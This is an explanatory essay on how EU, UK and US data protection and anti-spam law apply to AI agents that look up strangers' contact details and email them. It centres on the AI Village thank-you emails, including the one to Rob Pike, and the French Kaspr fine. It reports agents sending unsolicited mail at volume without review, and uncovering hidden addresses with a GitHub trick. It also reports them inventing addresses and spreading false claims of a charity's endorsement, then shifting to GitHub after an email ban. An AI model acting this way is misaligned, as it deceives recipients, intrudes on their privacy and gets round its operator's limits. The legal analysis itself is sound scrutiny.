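# Data protection law and AI agents that find people's contact details and write to them

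## How an agent comes to write to a stranger, and which laws are involved

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work, although nobody had told it to contact him or reviewed the message (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*).

An agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Its operator, which many legal texts call the deployer, is the person or body that starts it and gives it its goal and accounts. Some operators now set very broad goals. In Pike's case, the operator told the agent to do acts of kindness for "a variety of different humans" (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025) and left it to choose them.

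Three bodies of law are relevant to such a message. Data protection law governs the use of information about people, anti-spam law governs unsolicited messages, and a looser set of rules governs automated access to websites. Legislators wrote most of these rules before such agents existed. It is still unclear who is legally responsible for the message, and whether the law applies to a hobbyist, meaning a private individual who operates an agent outside any trade, profession or organisation.

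Statutes and judgments bind the people within their scope. A regulator's guidance has less force because it gives that regulator's reading of the law, and a court may disagree. Little of this law or guidance deals with agents that send email, so applying a general rule to an agent usually requires an inference, which is less certain than the rule.

### From a goal to a sent message

In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its early thinking on AI agents, which it does not offer as guidance. The ICO describes agents by four capabilities: they take in unstructured material such as web pages, plan, act (which includes interacting with people) and remember. Together, these capabilities are enough for an agent to take a message through six steps.

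The agent first chooses a person. The operator may not have supplied any names. The language model splits the goal into smaller tasks, one of which is deciding whom to write to. Candidates can come from a web search or from what the model learned in training, which probably favours people who are already well known.

The agent then needs an email address. Many people publish theirs on a staff page or personal site. Others reveal one without realizing it. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, adding ".patch" to the web address of a contribution brings up its author's email address. Willison found this method in the agent's log. An agent can also guess an address by joining a name to an employer's domain, but the guesses are often wrong. Agents in the same project had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and had invented most of the addresses.

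The agent then stores the address. A language model has no memory of its own, so developers add one as a separate component, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD. Short-term memory lasts for one run of the agent, while long-term memory keeps facts from one session to the next, in files or a database. An address saved in long-term memory for one letter can therefore still be there months later, when the agent has a different goal.

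To write the message, the agent software sends the model a prompt containing the person's name and whatever the agent has gathered about them, and the model returns the text. Unless the operator runs the model on its own machine, the prompt goes to another company. The AEPD describes calls to internet services as partial outputs, which are not addressed to the user, who may never see them, but can still contain personal information.

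The agent sends the message either by clicking through a webmail page, as a human would, or by using a programming interface. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts sending email among the actions that change something outside the system, and treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

The agent software, the model's servers and the mailbox may each keep a log after the message is sent. The AEPD warns that such logs can hold data on third parties who have nothing to do with the purpose of the work. Some operators also publish their records. The email to Pike ended with a notice that all conversations with the system appear online by default, so even an angry reply could have become public.

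### Why each step counts as processing

The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016. Article 4, which Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, reproduces in *Chapter I*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes contact details through which someone can reach a particular person, such as an email address, a telephone number or an account name. Judging by the wording, a guessed address is probably personal data too if it combines a real person's name with that person's employer, whether or not the mail arrives.

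Processing means any operation performed on personal data. Article 4 gives a long list of examples, and an agent's steps match them closely:

| Step | Examples in Article 4 that fit | Other law that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a person | consultation, use | website access rules, if the agent browses |
| Finding or guessing an address | collection, retrieval | website access rules |
| Storing it in memory | recording, storage | |
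| Composing | use; disclosure by transmission, if the model runs elsewhere | anti-spam law, for required content |
| Sending | use, disclosure by transmission | anti-spam law |
| Logging or publishing | recording, storage, dissemination | |

This matching applies the definition to agents and does not come from a court judgment. It is weakest for the choice of a person. If a model produces a famous name from its training without looking anything up, it is debatable whether the model has "consulted" anything. This makes little practical difference, because the agent then writes the name into its plan, which is recording.

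Collecting an address counts as processing even if the address was already public. In *Google Spain v AEPD* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine collects, retrieves, records, organises, stores, discloses and makes available the data it finds on web pages, and that each of these operations is processing. It did not matter that the engine handled all other information in the same way or, according to the summary in SCL's *Google Spain*, that the material had already appeared unaltered in the media. The court was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR's list of processing operations also includes all seven.

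Looking up a single address can count as processing, even though the ruling concerned a search engine that crawls the web constantly. The definition covers "any operation" and sets no minimum. Under Article 2, the regulation applies to processing wholly or partly by automated means.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* as a consultation draft on 7 July 2026. The EDPB considers that the GDPR applies whenever scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, includes extracting or storing personal data. It gives names, pictures and contact details as examples of data that identify someone directly. The draft concerns the bulk collection of text for training AI models, so it is relevant only by analogy to an agent looking for one address.

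Processing personal data can be lawful, but it brings certain duties. It needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, an organisation must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and balance that interest against the person's rights. An organisation that collects information from somewhere other than the person must also usually tell that person within a reasonable period, as the ICO, the regulator, explains in *Data protection and privacy risks*. The same chapter says that agents might seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, and uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people do not know that anyone is handling their data.

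Public bodies called supervisory authorities enforce these duties, such as the AEPD in Spain, the CNIL in France and the ICO in the UK. Some hobbyists could be exempt from the duties altogether, because Article 2 excludes what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity".

### The parties behind one message

The recipient sees one sender. Behind that sender there can be five separate parties:

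- the operator, who sets the goal and supplies the accounts;
- the author of the agent software, who wrote the program that connects a language model to a browser, a mailbox and a memory;
- the model developer, the company that trained the language model;
- the hosting company, on whose machines the agent runs;
- the mail provider, which supplies the account and delivers the message.

The sixth party is the recipient, who is the "data subject" under the GDPR. One organisation may fill several of these roles, as the non-profit Sage did when it both built and ran the system that wrote to Pike. The signature on an email can also mislead. Pike's was signed with the model's name, Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison came across people who were angry with the model's developer, Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

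The GDPR divides the parties that handle the data into controllers and processors. A controller determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of the processing, meaning why and how it happens. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for an employer. Most of the duties fall on the controller. An agent makes this test harder to apply, because the software itself selects much of how the data is processed.

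The software cannot be the controller under the present wording of Article 4, which reserves that role for a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or another body ("agency" here means an office, not a program). In its *Tech futures* report, the ICO likewise takes the view that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for the processing they do through them. Dividing that responsibility among the people and companies involved is harder. The first new risk listed in the report's executive summary is the allocation of controller and processor roles along the supply chain.

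### Which law governs which step

Data protection law covers the whole sequence, from choosing a name to publishing the log. The other two bodies of law each cover part of it, and they depend on different facts.

Anti-spam law governs the sending of messages and, to some extent, their content, since some statutes require a message to identify its sender truthfully or offer a way to opt out. The main texts are the ePrivacy Directive in the EU, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations in the UK and the CAN-SPAM Act in the United States. Many of the rules apply only to direct marketing, meaning messages addressed to particular people that promote goods, services or, in some countries, an organisation's aims. Sales pitches drafted by an agent clearly fall within this category, and Nannini and colleagues list both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive as applying to that use. It is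 much less clear whether the direct marketing rules cover a thank-you letter that sells nothing.

Rules on access to websites govern the search for an address. They include statutes against unauthorised access to computers, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the terms of use that a site sets for its visitors. Sites also use technical signals, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let humans through and keep programs out. The EDPB draft treats both as ways in which a site opposes scraping, and says that those who collect training data should exclude such sites. The injured party under these rules is typically the website's operator, and the person whose address the agent took may have no claim.

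Complying with one body of law therefore doesn't ensure compliance with the others. Suppose an agent finds a professor's address on a publicly accessible university staff page and sends a note of admiration. The agent has probably broken no access rule, and the note may also fall outside the anti-spam statutes if it promotes nothing. Under data protection law, the operator would still need a lawful basis for processing the professor's data, unless an exemption applies.

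Operators may come across a fourth law, the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Nannini and colleagues link outreach by agents to the transparency rules in Article 50 of the Act. The GDPR applies alongside it.

### The EU, the UK and the United States

The EU and the UK have separate versions of the GDPR. The UK kept the regulation as domestic law when it left the EU's legal order at the end of 2020, and has amended it since. In the current *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the definitions of personal data, processing and processor still match the EU's, and the definition of controller differs only by a cross-reference to a British statute. The UK text refers to the Information Commissioner where the EU text refers to supervisory authorities. Since August 2025 it has also contained its own definition of direct marketing, which it defines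 as advertising or marketing material "directed to particular individuals", by whatever means.

Since February 2026, the UK text has counted "technological development or demonstration" as scientific research, whether commercial or not, so far as it can reasonably be described as scientific. An operator might try to rely on this wording by calling an agent an experiment, but the label alone would not be enough.

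The EU regulation can also apply to operators outside the Union. Under Article 3, it covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union, wherever the processing happens. It covers a controller with no establishment there mainly if the controller offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. An American operator whose agent sends one unprompted compliment to a programmer in Berlin is not obviously doing either. Researching the programmer's online activity might count as monitoring, but a single lookup seems unlikely to be enough.

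The United States has no general federal counterpart to either regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses the country under the heading "No Comprehensive Federal Statute" and then covers state laws. So for a message between two Americans, no general federal law requires a lawful basis before an agent looks up and stores an address. The federal rules most likely to matter are those on spam and on access to computers, but neither covers the whole process of finding an address, storing it and writing to it.

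## The AI Village thank-you emails and the GDPR's lawful bases

The email to Rob Pike came from the AI Village, a project in which the American non-profit Sage gives a group of agents a computer each, a shared chat and a series of open-ended goals. Sage publishes the agents' records online, so outsiders can trace the email's history almost minute by minute.

### Four days of thank-you notes

On 22 December 2025 Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Binksmith did not mention email. According to AI Digest, the site that hosts the project, the agents worked almost entirely autonomously from then on.

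Several of the agents turned to email. Within an hour and a half, Claude Opus 4.5 had thanked the maintainer of core-js, a widely used software library, and it sent ten more notes that day. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The next day another agent wrote to 14 craft bloggers. On Christmas Eve, Haiku wrote to several people, including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and Opus found the ".patch" trick, which reveals a programmer's email address even when their GitHub profile hides it. These details come from a narrative that a language model wrote, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

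The evidence for the Pike email is firmer, because Willison extracted the raw records from the site. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus logged that it had taken Pike's address from a commit (a saved change) to the code of Go, a programming language Pike co-created. It had typed the address into Gmail's web page, but its session on the computer ended before it wrote anything else. Over three more sessions it added a subject line, typed six paragraphs, clicked "send" and checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. It logged the act as complete at 18:43.

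Pike was the third recipient on Opus's list that day, after the programmers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. Opus then named Torvalds and Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, as candidates for the next note, although Haiku had written to both the day before. Meanwhile, Haiku was writing to AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li.

By then the agents had one confirmed success, a warm reply from a chair-caning business in Canada, but they had also received complaints. The programmer Dan Abramov told Opus that spamming people was not kindness, and asked it to confirm that it had raised the subject with the other agents. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." AI Digest says the agents sent hundreds of emails, though the last running count in its narrative is 157 acts.

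On 26 December Binksmith barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions on GitHub instead, and 37 minutes after the first ban Binksmith also barred them from commenting or proposing code changes there. In a reply to Willison, Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner, but thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. In a later fundraising campaign, the agents needed approval from the project's staff before contacting anyone unsolicited.

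All of these rules are instructions to a language model, which may not follow them. Sage could have closed the agents' mailboxes instead, but as Willison points out, an agent with free use of a browser could register for another webmail account.

### The earlier emails to charities and journalists

Sage had already seen its agents do something similar. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 2025 post on the project's site, Tekofsky explains how four Claude agents came to try to send about 300 emails that autumn. Their goal at one point was to reduce global poverty, so they built a tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits and promoted it to NGOs. Later they had to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Only a few dozen messages reached a person, because the agents had invented addresses.

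Some emails also contained false claims. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied twice, declining the benefits tool both times. One agent nonetheless told the others that the charity had "validated" the tool, and over tens of emails this grew into a claim that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. One message said that a senior director at the charity had tested it. Some of the emails about the game included invented testimonials. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all of which Tekofsky considers truthful, and o3 sent none.

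Tekofsky's post now includes a note that Sage has told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Judging by Binksmith's reply to Willison, Sage gave that instruction only after the Christmas complaints. Sage therefore knew for at least a month that its agents would write to strangers if doing so served a goal, which could affect how a regulator views the later emails.

### The lawful bases that fail

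If the GDPR applies to Sage, an American non-profit, and Sage is the controller even when an agent picked the recipient, then Sage needs one of the six lawful bases for what its agents did with Pike's data. It cannot use the exemption for private individuals because it is an organisation.

Consent is the easiest lawful basis to rule out. The GDPR defines it as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Pike gave no such indication. Contributing code under an email address makes the address available without giving an experimenter permission to use it.

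The confirmation that Binksmith asked the agents to collect would not count either, because it could only come after the email. A controller must identify its lawful basis before it starts processing, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), the consultation version of European regulators' joint guidance on legitimate interests. The agent also could not have solved the problem by emailing Pike to ask for consent, because that email would have needed another lawful basis.

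The contract basis covers processing needed for a contract with the person, or for steps the person requests before signing one. Pike had not asked Sage for anything. The legal obligation and vital interests bases don't apply either, because no law required Sage to thank programmers and nobody's life depended on the emails. The public task basis needs a foundation in law, so a private body cannot give itself such a task by deciding that its project is good for society.

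### Legitimate interests and the Dutch tennis case

That leaves legitimate interests. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2024) is a good guide to how the test works. The case is usually called KNLTB, after the Dutch tennis federation that brought it. In 2018 the federation gave its members' details to two sponsors in return for payment. A sports retailer received names and addresses to post them a leaflet. The country's largest provider of games of chance also received dates of birth, telephone numbers and email addresses, for a telephone campaign. The Dutch regulator fined the federation €525,000. The federation challenged the fine in an Amsterdam court, which asked the Court of Justice what a legitimate interest is.

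The CJEU treated the interest, the need for the data and the balance against the person's rights as cumulative conditions, so a controller must meet all three to rely on this basis. The interest may be the controller's own or a third party's. The controller must prove that its processing is lawful, so missing evidence on any condition counts against it.

The tennis case only partly matches Sage's. The federation had a relationship with its members and passed their data to other companies for money. Sage sold nothing, which helps its case, but it had no relationship with Pike, which hurts it. The conditions are settled law, but their application to Sage below is an inference, and a court might disagree with it.

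### Finding an interest that counts

The CJEU held that a wide range of lawful interests can be legitimate, including purely commercial ones. It rejected the Dutch regulator's argument that only an interest recognised in legislation can qualify.

The EDPB accepts this but also requires the controller to state the interest clearly and precisely, and the interest must be real and present at the time. The guidelines give the example of a neighbourhood watch group that wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society". The EDPB considers this purpose too vague to assess because the group does not identify a particular safety problem.

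"Random acts of kindness" looks vague in the same way. It identifies no problem and no particular beneficiary, and it would exclude hardly any message to a stranger. Sage could not solve this by appealing to the public good, because the EDPB distinguishes the interests of the wider community from those of the controller or specific third parties, and only the latter count here.

Sage could rely on a better interest. Binksmith told Willison that the project aims to understand how well agents perform real-world tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, and that the agents need email accounts for this. That interest is fairly specific, and it was not speculative, because it describes what Sage does and the experiment was already running. If Sage had written it down before 22 December, it would probably qualify.

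But the EDPB expects a controller to carry out and document the whole assessment before processing begins. The explanation Binksmith gave on social media after a complaint is poor evidence that this happened. The interest must also be lawful, and it might not be if the email broke an anti-spam rule.

### Whether Sage needed to write to Pike

Processing must be more than useful to count as necessary. In KNLTB, the CJEU told the Amsterdam judges to check whether the federation could reasonably have achieved its aim just as effectively by means that intruded less on people's rights. It suggested that the federation could have told its members about the plan and asked whether they wanted sponsors to have their data. That would have let each member keep control, and the CJEU thought it might serve the federation's interest equally well.

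This suggestion does not fit a first contact between strangers well. The federation could already reach its members, whereas an agent that wants to ask a stranger for permission has to find an address and write to it. Sage could, however, have invited volunteers in public. The agents showed that this was feasible on 26 December, when they followed a community member's suggestion and built a working prototype of a web form on which people could ask for help, with a box to record their consent. According to AI Digest, this took them a few hours.

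Sage's best answer is that if the aim is to find out whether agents pester strangers, it can't test this on people who have signed up for the emails. This is a serious argument, but it fits badly with the interest that Binksmith described. An agent that runs a shop or organises an event has to write to suppliers and venues, but it doesn't need to send thank-you emails to famous programmers.

As Willison's criticism implies, Sage also had a less intrusive option, which was to have someone read each message before it went out. The agents would still have chosen the same people, found the same addresses and written the same words, so Sage would have learned nearly everything it did, except how the recipients reacted. Review would not have removed the processing altogether, because the agent would still have looked up and stored Pike's address, but it would have prevented the emails that caused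 the complaints. Necessity is therefore probably the hardest condition for Sage to meet.

### Weighing the interest against the recipient's rights

The case for Sage is strongest if one considers the email to Pike in isolation. Pike is a public figure in computing, and the EDPB lists public status as a factor in what a person can reasonably expect. The email concerned Pike's professional work, which the EDPB treats as less private than, for example, financial or location data. The address was in a public code repository, which does not by itself make processing lawful but can count in the controller's favour.

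The effect on Pike was also small by the standards of data protection law. The email was polite, disclosed that an AI system had sent it, asked for nothing, and could be deleted in a second. The EDPB says the balancing exercise is meant to prevent disproportionate effects, not every effect. Well-known programmers get letters from strangers, and if a student had typed the same six paragraphs by hand, few people would have thought of the GDPR.

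The first argument against Sage concerns the recipients' expectations. The CJEU attached particular importance to what the tennis federation's members could reasonably have expected when the federation collected their data. An address in a commit is there to identify who wrote the code. Its owner might expect a question about a bug, but probably not to be included in an experiment on language models. One of the EDPB's examples supports this argument. A company prints marketing flyers with photographs that people have posted of themselves online, and the EDPB concludes that those people could not reasonably have expected this. The argument is stronger when the ".patch" method reveals an address that the owner's profile hides, because the owner has taken a step to avoid this kind of mail.

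Scale also counts against Sage. The CJEU requires a court to consider the scale of the processing as well as its impact on the person. At their peak, the agents sent at least dozens of notes a day, and no human read them first. They kept separate, overlapping lists of candidates and treated silence as a reason to continue. People who replied risked having their replies end up online. The EDPB also wants controllers to consider the emotional impact on people who lose control over their information. Pike's public reply to the email was furious, though much of his anger was about the AI industry in general rather than the use of his email address.

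Much therefore depends on whether a court would assess the single email or the whole campaign. The EDPB says that a controller must balance the interests for each processing operation, which might favour looking at Pike alone, but it also accepts a combined assessment where many people clearly share the same interests. It seems better to assess the whole campaign here, because nobody at Sage made a decision about Pike. The only human decision was to start ten agents with a goal that rewarded volume, and that decision led to all the emails. Assessing each email separately would also let an operator send any number of them and defend each one as trivial.

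On this view, a single note to Pike would probably be lawful if a person at Sage had approved it, but the campaign as Sage ran it probably was not. The conclusion about the campaign is less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on what Sage wrote down beforehand. If Sage had made an internal assessment by then, its position would be considerably stronger.

Safeguards could also have tipped the balancing test in Sage's favour, but only if they went beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB gives the example of an unconditional right to object. Natural equivalents for an agent would be a limit on the number of messages, human review and a rule against using addresses from hidden profiles.

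### What an open-ended goal does to purpose limitation

Besides having a lawful basis, a controller must follow the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation. Article 5 requires personal data to be collected "for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not processed further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The rule assumes that someone knows what the data is for when they collect it.

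The EDPB distinguishes a purpose from an interest. An interest is the broader benefit the controller hopes for, such as selling more products, while a purpose is the specific reason for processing the data, such as sending an advertisement. Sage's interest was to learn about agents. Its purpose is less clear, and there are two candidates.

One possible purpose is the goal that Binksmith set. It has the advantage that a human chose it in advance, but "acts of kindness" would cover almost any use of almost anyone's data, including looking up a stranger's birthday, home address or recent bereavement. It is too broad to limit the use of data as Article 5 requires.

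The other possible purpose is the task Opus set itself, to thank Pike for Go, Plan 9 and UTF-8. That is specific enough, but software formulated it about three days after the humans had finished giving instructions, and nobody at Sage knew about it when Opus collected the address. The EDPB says that the controller must identify the purpose from the outset of the processing. It is an open question whether an agent's own plan can satisfy that requirement on the controller's behalf. An operator could argue that a log entry written just before the agent looks up an address is more explicit than most human employees' intentions, but Opus's entry recorded what it had already done.

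A change of goal creates a further problem because the agents keep memories and tracking spreadsheets from one day to the next. The AI Village went from a chess tournament to acts of kindness in a single afternoon. If an agent had used Pike's address in January to promote a puzzle game, that would have been a new purpose. The operator would have had to check that it was compatible with the original one, as Article 6(4) requires, or find another justification such as consent. Advertising a game seems unlikely to be compatible with saying thank you.

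Sage also could not keep the addresses just because they might be useful later. The EDPB describes a newspaper that builds a database of former subscribers in case it launches a new magazine. Since the newspaper has no concrete plan for one, its interest is hypothetical and does not count as legitimate. An agent that keeps a contact list for whatever its next goal may be also has only a hypothetical interest.

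An operator can avoid most of this by setting a narrower goal, such as "Thank the maintainers of the five libraries we use most, at the addresses on their contact pages, and then delete the addresses." The agent still has plenty to do, and the operator has a purpose it can state to a regulator and a point at which the processing ends.

### Guessed addresses and accuracy

Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate, and controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The EDPB, citing the Court of Justice, notes that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose for which the controller collected it. It adds that errors are generally more likely when the data does not come from the person concerned.

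An email address is meant to reach someone. If an agent guesses a journalist's address by joining their name to a magazine's domain, and that address does not exist, the agent has stored a false statement about the journalist. The harm is slight if the message bounces, but greater if the address belongs to a colleague with a similar name, who then receives information about somebody else. The agent may also record in its memory that it has contacted the journalist, and later tasks may rely on that error.

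Many of the addresses from autumn 2025 probably fall outside this rule. An invented general inbox at a charity relates to an organisation, and the GDPR protects only people. An invented address that corresponds to nobody may also fall outside the rule. The rule applies where the agent guessed an address for a real, identifiable person.

False statements in the messages can raise the same issue. Heifer International has no data protection rights, but its senior director does. An email credited that person with testing a tool they had never tested, so it contained inaccurate personal data. Tekofsky found that one agent's memory held both the charity's rejection and the claim that it had endorsed the tool, so an operator who searched that memory for errors would have found the correct fact as well as the false claim.

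In December the agents checked their work with a routine they called "Law M", which confirmed that Gmail had displayed a "Message sent" notice and that the message was in the sent folder. Neither fact shows that the address belongs to the intended recipient. Taking an address from a commit is much more reliable, because the programmer's own software put it there, although it may be years out of date. This method therefore does quite well on accuracy, even though it does worst on the recipient's expectations. Guessing an address does badly on accuracy, but it doesn't uncover anything the person had hidden.

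### The right to object

When a controller relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 gives the person a right to object at any time, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop processing the data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. (There is a separate exception for data that a controller needs for legal claims.)

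This is a harder test for the controller than the original balance. The EDPB says the grounds must be essential to the controller, such as the need to protect its systems from serious and immediate harm. Showing that the earlier assessment was right is not enough. Being useful to an experiment would almost certainly not qualify.

Van Rossum's one-word reply gave no reasons and cited no GDPR article, but on the EDPB's reading it would probably still count as an objection. The GDPR sets no formal requirements for exercising these rights. A controller may ask for more detail, but it may not dismiss an objection merely because the person has said little about their situation. It must respond without undue delay and normally within a month.

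Sage stopped the emails within about a day, but an objection also covers stored data, because storage is processing too. Sage would also have had to deal with the address in the agent's memory, the mailbox and the published records. Someone who objects successfully can also demand erasure under Article 17. This matters here because the project publishes its logs, and they contained Pike's address, since Willison had to redact it before quoting them.

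The objection also has to reach someone who will act on it. Abramov and van Rossum replied to a mailbox that an agent operated. Opus found Abramov's message and passed it on, but an agent that had run out of time, or that classed the reply as an acknowledgement, might not have. An operator would therefore be unwise to rely on the agent alone. The operator would also need a record of who had objected, since an agent that didn't remember a complaint could find the same address again the following week.

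The right to object to direct marketing is absolute. Under Article 21(2) and (3), a person doesn't have to give reasons for objecting, and the controller must then stop using their data for that purpose. The EDPB confirms that the controller cannot refuse by citing overriding grounds of its own. The autumn emails about the benefits tool and the puzzle game come much closer to direct marketing than the thank-you notes, whose only promotional content was a link to the project under the signature. Whether either group legally counts as marketing or spam depends on definitions in other statutes.

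Under the GDPR's preamble, a controller may regard direct marketing as a legitimate interest, and the CJEU relied on that passage in KNLTB. Emails from an agent advertising a game therefore serve a more clearly recognised interest than emails from an agent told to be kind. But the recipient of the advertisement can object without giving a reason, and the use of their data for marketing must then stop.

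### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon amend the rule that most of this analysis depends on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. A new Article 88c would have allowed controllers to rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first opposed the new article in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the version of 21 May also left it out. But the position that the governments agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes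 the article again, now numbered 88bis.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises the article as allowing personal data to be processed without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), to operate an AI system or model as well as to develop one. An agent that looks up an address and writes to it is an AI system in operation, so the article could plausibly apply to the Pike email.

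People disagree about how much it would then permit. *AI* (2026), a critique by the privacy campaign group noyb, gives the broadest reading, in which the law would automatically assume that a company using AI has an overriding legitimate interest. If that is correct, the balancing exercise would largely disappear and Sage would have its lawful basis. Cornelißen's summary seems to support a narrower reading at least as well. Because the article refers back to Article 6(1)(f), it may only confirm that developing or operating AI can be a legitimate interest, and a controller would still have to show necessity and a fair balance. For the AI Village, that would settle only the legitimate-interest condition, which Sage could most easily have met anyway.

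Some things would stay the same on either reading. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments' text keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data, so an email address in a commit would still be covered. The text also refers expressly to the right to object in Article 21. noyb says this is no real safeguard because the right would apply without the reference. A "Stop" from someone in van Rossum's position would therefore still have legal force.

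None of this is law yet. The governments' text is a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission. Those negotiations cannot start until the Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. Until any changes take effect, an operator whose agent writes to strangers has to satisfy all three conditions of the existing test.

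## The French fine against Kaspr for collecting contact details from LinkedIn

On 5 December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined the company Kaspr €240,000, in particular for collecting contact details that LinkedIn members had chosen to hide. Kaspr had collected details for about 160 million contacts, and the CNIL penalised it for doing so even though other companies sent the messages. The case did not involve an AI agent, but an agent also collects contact details when it looks up a stranger's address.

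### How Kaspr collected the details

Kaspr sold a Chrome extension. When a paying customer opened someone's LinkedIn profile, the extension displayed that person's professional contact details. It took them from a database that Kaspr had built from LinkedIn and other sites, such as domain name registries. Customers generally used the details for sales, recruitment or identity checks, according to the CNIL's *Data scraping* (2024), a summary of the decision.

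LinkedIn members can show their contact details to nobody, to their direct connections, to their direct and second-degree connections, or to everyone. Kaspr got around these settings through its customers. The French law firm Derriennic's *Newsletter RGPD/Data* (2025) explains that Kaspr's extension synchronised with each customer's LinkedIn account, and Kaspr collected details from the profiles of that customer's connections. Someone who had shown a phone number only to direct connections could end up in the database because one of them had installed the extension.

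The CNIL investigated Kaspr after many people complained about messages from its customers. If an AI agent sends an unwelcome email, a complaint about it could likewise lead to questions for the operator about how the agent got the address.

The EDPB's *Data scraping* lists France as the lead authority and all the other national authorities as concerned authorities, and the CNIL adopted the fine in cooperation with them. The decision is still a regulator's, so a court could take a different view.

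### Hidden and public contact details

Kaspr relied on legitimate interests, the lawful basis Sage would probably also need for the AI Village emails. The CNIL rejected that basis for members who had restricted who could see their details. Letting connections see a phone number does not authorise an outside company to collect it, and these members had no relevant relationship with Kaspr. Their right to privacy therefore outweighed Kaspr's interest in running the extension.

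The CNIL did not extend this finding to members who had left their details visible to everyone, and its summary describes that part of the collection as lawful. Derriennic points out that LinkedIn's terms largely prohibit automated collection, which could have led the CNIL to conclude that members with public profiles did not expect it either. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, American courts treated the scraping of LinkedIn profiles mainly as a dispute between the scraper and the site, whereas the CNIL focused on what the members had chosen.

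This gives only limited support to an operator whose agent takes an address from a fully public page, because Kaspr also broke the retention rules when it handled public details, and the duty to inform people applied to those details too.

The decision is harder to apply when an agent uses its operator's own LinkedIn account. Suppose the agent copies an address that only direct connections can see. The person agreed to let the operator see that address, so a single message from the operator is much closer to what the person's visibility setting allows than Kaspr's database was. But if the company behind the agent software also saves the address for its other customers, that company is doing roughly what Kaspr did.

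The ".patch" method, which the AI Village agent used to find programmers' addresses, is partly similar to Kaspr's. A programmer who hides an address on a GitHub profile has made a similar choice to the LinkedIn members, but anyone who knows the method can read the address, while Kaspr needed access to a connection's account. A regulator could reasonably decide either way. The CNIL's reasoning slightly favours the programmer, because it depends on what people expect and not on what is technically possible.

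The CNIL had already fined Nestor, a company that prepares and delivers meals for office workers and that scraped social networks to find customers. Haas Avocats' *Commercial prospecting in France* reported the €20,000 fine at the beginning of 2021. Nestor resembles an agent's operator more than Kaspr does, because it wanted the contacts for its own use, although it too was selling something.

### Retention, late notices and vague answers

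Kaspr kept contact details for five years and restarted that period whenever it updated a record, usually when the person changed jobs. Someone who changed jobs every three or four years could therefore stay in the database for an entire career. The CNIL found this disproportionate and ordered Kaspr to stop renewing the period automatically.

An agent with long-term memory can produce the same result by accident. If it saves the address with a new date each time it revisits a staff page, a rule that deletes entries after a certain time may never take effect. Five years would be far too long for an agent that needed the address for one thank-you letter. Its operator could set the deletion date based on the day of the letter and keep that date even if the agent looks up the address again.

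For four years after it introduced the extension, Kaspr also failed to tell people that it had their data. In 2022 it began notifying them by email, with a link for objecting. The email was in English, and the CNIL held that this did not give people transparent and comprehensible information. Kaspr now provides the information in all the official languages of the EU. An operator would struggle to defend an English-only notice to someone in Lyon, because the language model that wrote the message could usually have written the notice in French.

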